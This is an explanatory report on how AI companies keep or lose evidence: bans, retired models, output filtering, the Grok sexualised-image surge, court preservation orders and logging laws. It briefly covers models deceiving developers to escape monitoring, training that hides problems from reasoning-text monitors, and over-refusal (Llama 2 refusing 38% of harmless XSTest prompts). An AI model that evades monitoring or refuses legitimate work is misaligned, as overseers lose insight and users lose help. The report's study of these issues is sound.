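When a company bans a user, it normally also cuts off the user's access to their saved conversations. The user may have copies elsewhere, but someone who planned a crime has reason to destroy them, and the ban gives that person warning. The company is then often the only one with a usable record. It also knows what it decided about the account and why, and it may have to answer for that decision.

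In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Researchers can study the articles and posts these campaigns published, but not the prompts behind them, the drafts the operators rejected or the requests the model refused, so they have to take much of the company's attribution on trust. Twitter used to publish an archive of influence operations, which let outsiders analyse every post from the accounts it had closed. Publishing chats this way would be harder, because a prompt can contain a stranger's personal details or instructions that others could copy. OpenAI could still give vetted researchers access to a campaign's prompts, as Twitter planned to do with its data.

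### Retired models

A log shows what a model wrote on one occasion. To find out whether that reply was rare or typical, investigators need to run the same model again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one repeat proves little. If a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 200 attempts on average, an investigator who tries 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. The investigator would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

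Once a company retires a model, outsiders can't try to reproduce a faulty reply. They need the exact version, because the company may have trained the fault out of its successor. OpenAI identifies many API models by date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which helps if someone recorded the name at the time. Consumer chatbots can change models without users noticing. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, three days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, on a schedule it had announced in January. No public account appears to identify the model that produced the replies now in dispute.

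Retiring a model can also affect the versions customers have tuned from it. Before Google retired Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 October 2026, a customer asked on Google's developer forum whether tuned versions could have an extension or a way to migrate. If a firm had used such a version to screen job applicants and a rejected candidate later sued, the firm might be unable to rerun the old application.

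Retiring a model does not require deleting it. The company stops offering the model but can keep its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment does not give investigators a right to run a retired model. OpenAI has made no commitment as broad, but Altman wrote on social media in April 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights for future historians. Retirement is less of a risk for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who saved a copy can still run them.

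Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so three copies would cost about $120 a month at the price assumed earlier for evidence lockers. Keeping the model runnable costs far more because it needs suitable hardware and software, and the company also has to protect the weights from theft. To reproduce an incident, investigators would also need the hidden instructions the company gave the model, the tools it could use, the filters around it and the user's earlier messages. Many of these change more often than the model does.

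## What is lost when AI outputs are suppressed

Output suppression means preventing an AI system's output from being produced, shown or kept. A company can filter a model's training data, train the model to refuse, block a user's prompt, stop an answer midway, or take down generated material after release.

Early suppression is usually better for victims. If a filter blocks a request for a fake nude of a schoolgirl, nobody can share the picture, and a log of the request is still evidence of the attempt. But early suppression also leaves outsiders with less evidence for checking whether the company blocked the wrong things or overstated how well its blocking works.

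### Filtering training data

Before training a model, a developer usually filters out material it considers harmful or worthless. The original web pages mostly stay online, but the record of the filtering is lost. The developer normally has the filter's code and perhaps some totals, but has little reason to store billions of rejected items and rarely publishes any of this information. If a model outputs almost nothing about a massacre, outsiders can't tell whether a violence filter removed the testimony or nobody wrote it down.

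Outside researchers can find out what a filter removed when the developer publishes its rules and someone else has kept the unfiltered data. Google described how it had built C4, a large text dataset, from pages saved by the nonprofit Common Crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues could therefore compare the text before and after filtering. A list of banned words had removed about 42% of the documents that their software classed as African American English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White American English.

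### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to images, each with a caption. The images stayed on other people's websites, and developers downloaded them from there. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the list.

Outsiders could check the list because it was public. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material. He had compared images with perceptual hashes of known material, and child protection specialists confirmed many of the matches. LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups and other partners, including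 1,008 from Thiel's study.

For about eight months, people auditing models trained on LAION-5B had no official copy of the data. A researcher who wanted to know why Stable Diffusion drew most doctors as men could not get the captions from LAION. Unofficial copies survived, but anyone who had also downloaded the images might have illegal ones.

The cleaned version restored most of this access, but it isn't the list the older models were trained on. An auditor can't use it to study how the missing images affected a model, which may be the most serious question about them. The withdrawal also didn't change models developers had already trained, and people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion could keep using it.

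LAION was right to stop distributing the links. A child protection centre could have kept the original list and answered auditors' questions about it without showing anyone an image, but nobody appears to have arranged this. The case also gives developers a reason to keep their datasets secret, because outsiders can't find illegal images in a dataset they never see.

### Refusals and blocked prompts

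When a model refuses a request because it was trained to, the provider by default logs the refusal like any other reply and keeps it for as long as other chats. The log may not mark it as a safety event, because no separate filter acted, so a count of blocked requests can miss it. The refusal also doesn't show what the model could have produced. To find out, an auditor might need the model from before its safety training, which companies seldom let outsiders access.

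A separate classifier can instead reject a prompt before the model processes it. The company may log the prompt, the score and the classifier's version, or only the fact that the classifier blocked something. Even the full prompt can be poor evidence without the earlier messages, because a user who asks how to kill someone may mean a character in a video game.

Wrongly blocking AI outputs could hamper people who investigate atrocities. Suppose an investigator asks a chatbot to translate a militia commander's speech calling for killings, or to sort 5,000 videos by type of injury. A filter can misclassify these requests as incitement or gore. The investigator would notice a refusal, but she might not notice if the translation softened the threats, and the softened version could mislead a court about the commander's intent.

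The evidence that filters obstruct this work is anecdotal at best. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often current systems refuse to translate or classify real atrocity material. The nearest research is XSTest, a 2023 test by Paul Röttger and colleagues that uses 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, but that model is long out of date, and a short question is very different from a long witness statement. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) provides slight evidence on the other side. It describes using Google's Gemini to classify 20,000 AI-generated images, about half of which showed people in minimal clothing, and mentions no refusals. Investigators can avoid a provider's filters by running a downloadable model on their own computers, though the model itself may still refuse.

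### Interrupted answers and reasoning text

Some systems check an answer while the model is still writing it. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's chatbot watched it begin answers on subjects politically sensitive in China, then replace them with an apology. The model never generates the rest of such an answer, and providers seldom say whether they keep the part it had already written. If a company stores only the apology, a user's screenshot may be the only evidence of what was on the screen. A log used as evidence has to separate the text the model generated from the text the user saw, because a court may need to know what someone had read before acting on it.

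Companies may also want to clean up a model's reasoning text, but penalising unwanted text in training can hide a problem without fixing it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it could not train the reasoning text to follow company policy or please users if it wanted to monitor that text. In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged developers to consider how their training choices affect what monitors can learn from reasoning text.

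A model's chain of thought is better evidence when the developer hasn't directly trained its content, but it is also harder to obtain because it may contain things the company would not want to publish. OpenAI gave this as one reason for showing o1's users only a summary. Outsiders also have to take a developer's word that it follows its own policy.

### What a falling count can mean

Suppose a company reports that it found 500 harmful outputs in January and 100 in February. The reported figure depends on how many people tried, how often the company stopped them, and how much of the rest it recorded:

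harmful outputs counted = attempts × (1 − share blocked) × share recorded

The table uses invented numbers to show three explanations for the same fall.

| Month | Attempts | Share blocked | Harmful outputs produced | Share recorded | Harmful outputs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| February, if attempts fell | 2,000 | 90% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| February, if blocking improved | 10,000 | 98% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
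| February, if most recording stopped | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the system produces as much harmful material as it did in January. This could happen without anyone trying to deceive, for example if large customers moved to zero-retention contracts.

To tell these cases apart, an overseer needs to know how many attempts there were, how many the company blocked at each point, how many harmful outputs it found, and what share of all traffic it recorded and checked. The overseer also needs to know whether the company changed its classifier or its definition of harm between the two months. Attempts are hard to count because the company recognises most of them with its own classifier. If the classifier misses a new kind of request, attempts and harmful outputs will both seem to fall. People have to check a random sample of all traffic to find out how much the classifier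 misses.

Two other figures help show whether apparent success is misleading. One is the number of wrongful blocks, since a company could reach zero harmful outputs by refusing everything. The other is the count for each product that uses the model, because users blocked in one may move to another.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Outsiders had almost none of these figures when users flooded X with sexualised pictures made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, which also owned X. Anyone on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result publicly. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress the people in ordinary photos or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported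 that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse online, found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that seemed to have come from Grok, according to CP24's *EU orders X to keep Grok documents for longer* (2026).

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could generate sexual images in private. A count of public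 posts on X would therefore have fallen even if some users had moved to the app.

X also took down posts, and said on 4 January that it removed all illegal content and permanently suspended the accounts involved. Two days earlier, Bouchaud had found that most of the collected content was still online. Indian government sources said that X had blocked around 3,500 items and permanently deleted more than 600 accounts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (2026). It is not publicly known whether X destroyed its own copies or only closed the accounts. If it destroyed the account data, a woman who wants to take legal action over a fake picture may be unable to find out who requested it.

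Images also remained on Grok's website. That June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician there, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### How outsiders measured the images

Because Grok posted in public, outsiders could save examples before X took them down. Conger and her colleagues at *The New York Times* got the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised. From this it estimated that about three million of 4.6 million images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's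 AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

After the restrictions, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected about two million public conversations with Grok for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) and studied those in which Grok had made an image. An AI model running on their own computers flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and one person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526.

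| Study | What it examined | Dates | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images | 19 February to 27 March | In about 3%, a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok made it |

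The 65% and 3% in the table aren't comparable, so they don't show that abuse fell. CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. Their data also began after both of X's restrictions, and they say they can't tell whether abuse had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The estimate is less certain because the images from another 1,436 conversations were no longer available. Users may have deleted them, or X may have taken them down. The rate for the whole set would be just under 3% if none of those conversations was abusive and 5.8% if all of them were. The true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, but X's moderators would have had most reason to take down the abusive images, so good moderation could make the abuse look rarer than it was.

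Nine users accounted for about a fifth of the 1,526 cases, so X could have noticeably reduced the count by closing their accounts, without improving Grok's safeguards.

A saved picture may not be enough to show abuse. Many users reached a sexualised image through small edits that could each look harmless, and three reviewers who checked a sample of the conversations sometimes disagreed because an earlier image was missing. Investigators need the original photo and the whole exchange, as well as the final picture, to judge such a case.

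The best-known figure for sexualised images of children made by Grok, more than 23,000, is an estimate that CCDH calculated from 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" child abuse images, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image met the legal definition.

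X could have settled many of these questions with its own data, but in late 2025 it refused a request that Fontana and colleagues made under the EU rule on researchers' access to public data. They then used ten accounts created for the study, and they acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes a similar refusal to AlgorithmWatch, a group that wanted to detect "nudify" apps. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers such access.

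### The European Commission's order

On 8 January 2026 the Commission announced that X had to keep "all internal documents and data relating to Grok" until the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. The order extended one from January 2025 that covered changes to the algorithms that recommend posts, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* recounts. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said the Commission doubted that X was complying with EU rules and that it might need to see the documents.

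The European Commission then opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Internal records could show how many requests Grok refused, when staff learned of the abuse, and who decided which safeguards to use. The outcome of lawsuits may depend on the same questions. On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X and Grok's developer. They allege that executives decided to allow sexual deepfakes and child abuse material to win users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Emails and meeting notes might prove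 such a decision where the pictures alone can't. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The order can't preserve records that X never made. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a low risk. The lack of a Grok assessment is useful evidence because EU law requires large platforms to assess such risks.

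It is also unclear how much user material the order protects, because the Commission's public statements do not specify whether "data relating to Grok" includes every prompt and image, or pictures that users delete themselves. The order came eight days after the surge began. The earlier order ran only to 31 December 2025 and mainly concerned X's algorithms, so X may have been free to delete records about Grok in the first week of January. The Commission can obtain whatever X has kept by requesting it, but the order gives victims and researchers no access.

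By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not decided the case. X's duty under the order ends on 31 December unless the Commission extends it again.

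## Court orders and laws that make AI companies keep records

Duties to keep evidence often start only after harm has begun. The European Commission, for example, ordered X to keep its Grok records only after users had begun making sexualised images in bulk. In a copyright case, a US court made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted. That order, which applied for four and a half months in 2025, was probably the broadest preservation order against an AI company. Newer laws in the EU, California and New York instead require companies to make certain records or reports before anyone sues.

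### The order to keep deleted chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and that the chatbot sometimes repeated them to users. Several other publishers brought similar cases. Users' chats would be the best evidence of this repetition, but when users deleted chats, OpenAI normally erased them from its systems within 30 days.

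In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused "wholesale preservation", according to her *Order* (2025), and asked OpenAI whether it could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. By May OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep the chats without an order, and the publishers had told her that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May she ordered the company to keep all chat data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

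Wang worried that the chats users deleted might be the ones that mattered to the case. According to The American Bazaar, she described a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is plausible, but people delete chats for many reasons, and no public evidence shows that infringers do it more often.

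The day after Wang issued her order, OpenAI told her it would force the company to disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses, schools and governments. In a formal objection that June, OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said no evidence before the court justified it.

The order did not give the publishers the deleted chats. Lightcap (2025) wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that OpenAI stored them separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open them. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, and Wang also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Many large customers therefore kept the control over deletion that ordinary users lost.

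The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve chats as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them apparently small news sites. It can again delete most users' chats on its normal schedule, but it still stores some that users deleted between April and September 2025.

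### The sample of 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, and the parties agreed on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work.

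Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025, and Judge Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, as reported in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Even chats that contain no news articles are relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use, because they show how people normally use ChatGPT. They are also needed to calculate how often the chatbot repeats an article.

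Wang relied on three protections for users, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the material. These protections are substantial, though the personal details people share can still identify them after software removes their names. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. His criticism applies well to saved chats, which OpenAI keeps without a time limit, but less well to the deleted chats it had wanted to erase.

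In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say the company produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". The publishers say they received a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chats, from before it had a filter to stop it repeating protected text. She put off a decision on penalties, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say OpenAI had removed identifying details from 78 million of these chats by June 2023, yet told the court that preparing even 20 million would be slow and expensive. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers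 were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that an expert found 24 word-for-word repetitions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates.

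The publishers object that over a million of the chats chosen for the sample, about 5%, were gone by the time OpenAI produced it, and that the company replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Deletion on this scale cannot by itself explain the low rate. If the missing million had repeated articles ten times as often as the rest, the total would have been about 35 instead of 24.

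Chats deleted before anyone drew the sample could matter more. If users had deleted 10% of all chats, and those chats repeated articles 100 times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 11 times the reported one. That rate would still be low, but across ten billion chats it would mean roughly 131,000 repetitions instead of 12,000. The publishers also argue that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages, where it may be more likely to repeat an article.

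The publishers were right that they needed the chats and that OpenAI could not restore them after deletion, but OpenAI was also right that the 2025 order reached vast numbers of people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI deleted chats for more than 16 months and then kept almost everything for four months, which was a poor result for both sides. If it had saved a random, anonymous sample from the day the *Times* sued, it would have kept better evidence and far less private material. Wang raised part of this idea in January 2025 by asking about anonymising the data.

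The dispute has now delayed part of the case. In September 2026 all sides asked Stein to rule without a trial, but the publishers pressed their claims about ChatGPT's answers only against Microsoft because the motion to punish OpenAI was still pending (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). Stein had not ruled by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*) and appears not to have done so by early December.

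### When the duty to keep evidence begins

In US civil cases, a party must keep evidence, even without a court order, once it knows that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. The party must then suspend routine deletion of relevant material and tell its staff to keep it, which lawyers call a litigation hold. OpenAI's duty began no later than December 2023, when the *Times* filed its complaint. The parties disagree about what the duty required, since OpenAI said it could not pick out only the chats that contained the publishers' work.

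Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs penalties for losing electronic records. A judge can impose them only if the party should have kept the record, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the record can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than needed to repair the harm. The heaviest penalties require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to do the same, or decide the case against that party.

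The publishers want Stein to find that the missing chats would have shown substantial copying, and to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege intent. OpenAI can answer that it deleted chats under a policy adopted to protect users, and deletion under a routine policy is usually poor evidence of intent. That argument is weaker for anything it deleted after Wang's order. OpenAI also accuses the *Times* of deleting records of its own employees' use of OpenAI's models.

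When a company deletes chats automatically, whether it is at fault for losing one depends on when its duty to keep that chat began. Suppose a chatbot gives a woman dangerous medical advice on 1 March, and she deletes the chat that evening. On 10 March she tells customer support that the advice put her in hospital. The company's system erases the chat on 31 March, and her lawyer first writes to the company in May. If the duty began with the lawyer's letter, the company did nothing wrong and faces no penalty. If it began with her message to customer support, the company should have stopped the deletion.

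Courts don't normally require a company to keep chats just because it might someday be sued. But the company's own safety systems may warn it of a more specific risk. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account eight months before the shooting. Families in a similar case could argue that such a ban shows the company should have foreseen a lawsuit. If courts agreed, companies would have to keep more flagged chats, but they would also have a reason to flag fewer.

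### Records and reports required in advance

A law can avoid arguments about when record-keeping should have started by requiring records from the beginning. The table lists the main duties in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU entries include the 2026 amendments, which postponed most duties for high-risk systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices.

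| Rule | Duty | Deadline or minimum period | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs | Six months | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably the same dates |
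| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general models must document and report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

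The postponement does not explicitly apply to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 73. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

If an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be able to log events that help people recognise risks and monitor how it works. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, requires something different. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that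 led to a match, and who checked the result. For hiring systems, the company has much more freedom to decide which events are relevant.

A rejected applicant who first suspects discrimination after nine months may find that the logs are gone. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could still learn how the system was designed to work, but not how it treated that applicant. Authorities can request the logs, but the Act gives the applicant no direct right to them. These rules usually don't cover ordinary chatbot conversations, because a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. A system already in use when the rules take effect is also generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

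The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, also helps some injured people get evidence. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If someone has a plausible claim for an injury, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But the company has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so the presumption probably does not apply to logs it had already lawfully deleted.

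### Incident reports and altered systems

Serious incidents under the AI Act include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider's reporting deadline runs from the day it learns of the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first.

Engineers who fix a system after an accident can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act therefore requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if a hospital's triage system sends a patient home and the patient dies, the provider must tell the regulator before retraining the model to test a theory.

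But this protection is narrow. The provider has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission. The ban covers investigations, so a provider might argue that it does not cover urgent repairs. Article 73 also does not expressly require the provider to save a copy of the system as it was on the day of the accident, although that would be the simplest way to protect the evidence.

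The duties for the most powerful general models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice on these duties agree to keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years, compared with a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems.

### California and New York

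California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes and the loss of control over AI. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a death or injury that results from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. It covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

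Most of the harm in current lawsuits falls below these thresholds. A chatbot that encourages one person to commit suicide would not normally trigger a report, and neither would the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people were killed. When a report is required, it need only give the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

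SB 53's clearest retention rule applies to the safety documents that developers publish. A developer that blacks out part of one must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require developers to keep chats or logs. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for such large companies.

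The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law closely follows California's text and appears to have dropped these record-keeping requirements. It does give companies much less time than California's law to report incidents, so a regulator who learns of an incident after three days can still ask for logs that a company would erase after 30 days.

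### The FTC's demand for incident documents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has no logging law specific to AI. It used its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices when it investigated Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies. The FTC had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

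The FTC's subpoenas can obtain only documents that exist. If a company's staff discussed a failure on a call and fixed it that afternoon without writing a report, there may be nothing to send. OpenAI's default settings would have deleted an ordinary API request from April by July unless the company had flagged it. The FTC can also demand written answers and testimony, and it later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives, but people's memories are less reliable than a log made at the time.

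This also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that documents every near miss gives the agency a long list of problems, while one that writes little down may look safer. A law requiring all companies to make the same records would remove much of this disadvantage.

### The comparison with flight recorders

Aviation solved part of this problem decades ago by requiring flight recorders. Large airliners must carry two. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls for at least the last 25 hours, and the other stores sound from the cockpit. US rules specify up to 88 measurements, depending on the aircraft's age, and an airline can't leave one out because it might be embarrassing. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should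 carry an equivalent recorder.

After a serious accident in the United States, the airline must preserve its flight recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them. The Board investigates causes and does not punish anyone. It may publish a transcript of relevant cockpit conversation but not the audio. The aviation regulator may not use the voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence, and courts can let the parties to a lawsuit have access to it only under strict conditions. Pilots accept the recording partly because of these limits.

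Even this system has lost evidence to a short retention period. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder in time. It held only two hours of sound, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. Congress responded that May by requiring 25-hour recorders on new airliners, and on older ones by 2030.

An AI company's logs differ from a flight recorder in three ways. A crash is obvious and usually stops the recorder, so 25 hours of recording is normally enough, but a biased hiring system can run for years before anyone notices. Aviation engineers know which measurements explain most accidents, but even a complete log of a language model's inputs and outputs may not show why it gave a particular answer. No independent board takes custody of an AI company's logs after an accident, so the company under investigation usually keeps them.

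The privacy problem is also much larger. A cockpit recorder captures a few professionals who know it is running, and not the passengers' conversations, whereas a chatbot's log consists largely of what its customers said. The comparison therefore works best for an AI agent's actions, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the permissions it used. A company could keep records of these actions for years with much less intrusion than keeping conversations, although file names and commands can reveal private matters too.

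## Designs that block harm and keep the record

Engineers already have most of the parts for a system that would block a harmful AI output as quickly as today's filters do and keep a record, as flight recorders do in aviation, with enough information for someone to check the decision years later.

### A store in layers

When a filter flags a chatbot's answer, the system withholds it without waiting for a person to review it. The system logs the time, the rule triggered, the filter's score, and the versions of the model and the filter. It encrypts the prompt and the blocked answer and moves them to a store that most of the company's staff can't read. After a set period, it deletes the prompt and answer but keeps the log entry. A defined event, such as a complaint, suspends the deletion.

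A system can block an action before the log entry is safely on disk, because a blocked action sends nothing outside the system. When an agent makes a payment, the system should save the entry first, because a crash after the payment but before the entry would leave the payment unrecorded. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) tests software that works in this order, storing a durable record of each policy decision before acknowledging it.

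The periods in the table are only examples.

| Layer | What it holds | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Time, rule, score, software versions, a code for the account, a hash of the content | 3 years | The company and its regulator |
| Account link | The name behind each code | As long as the content | A few staff, with a recorded reason |
| Content | The prompt, the blocked answer and the messages before it | 90 days, unless something suspends deletion | Any three of five custodians |
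| Random sample | The content of a small share of all conversations | 3 years | Independent auditors |

The log is kept longer than the content because it reveals less about people and can still be used to answer many questions, such as whether blocks doubled after an update. It doesn't show whether a block was right, so the sample has to be kept as long as the log.

An AI agent needs a fuller record than a chatbot does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. It also recommends recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after the agent uses it.

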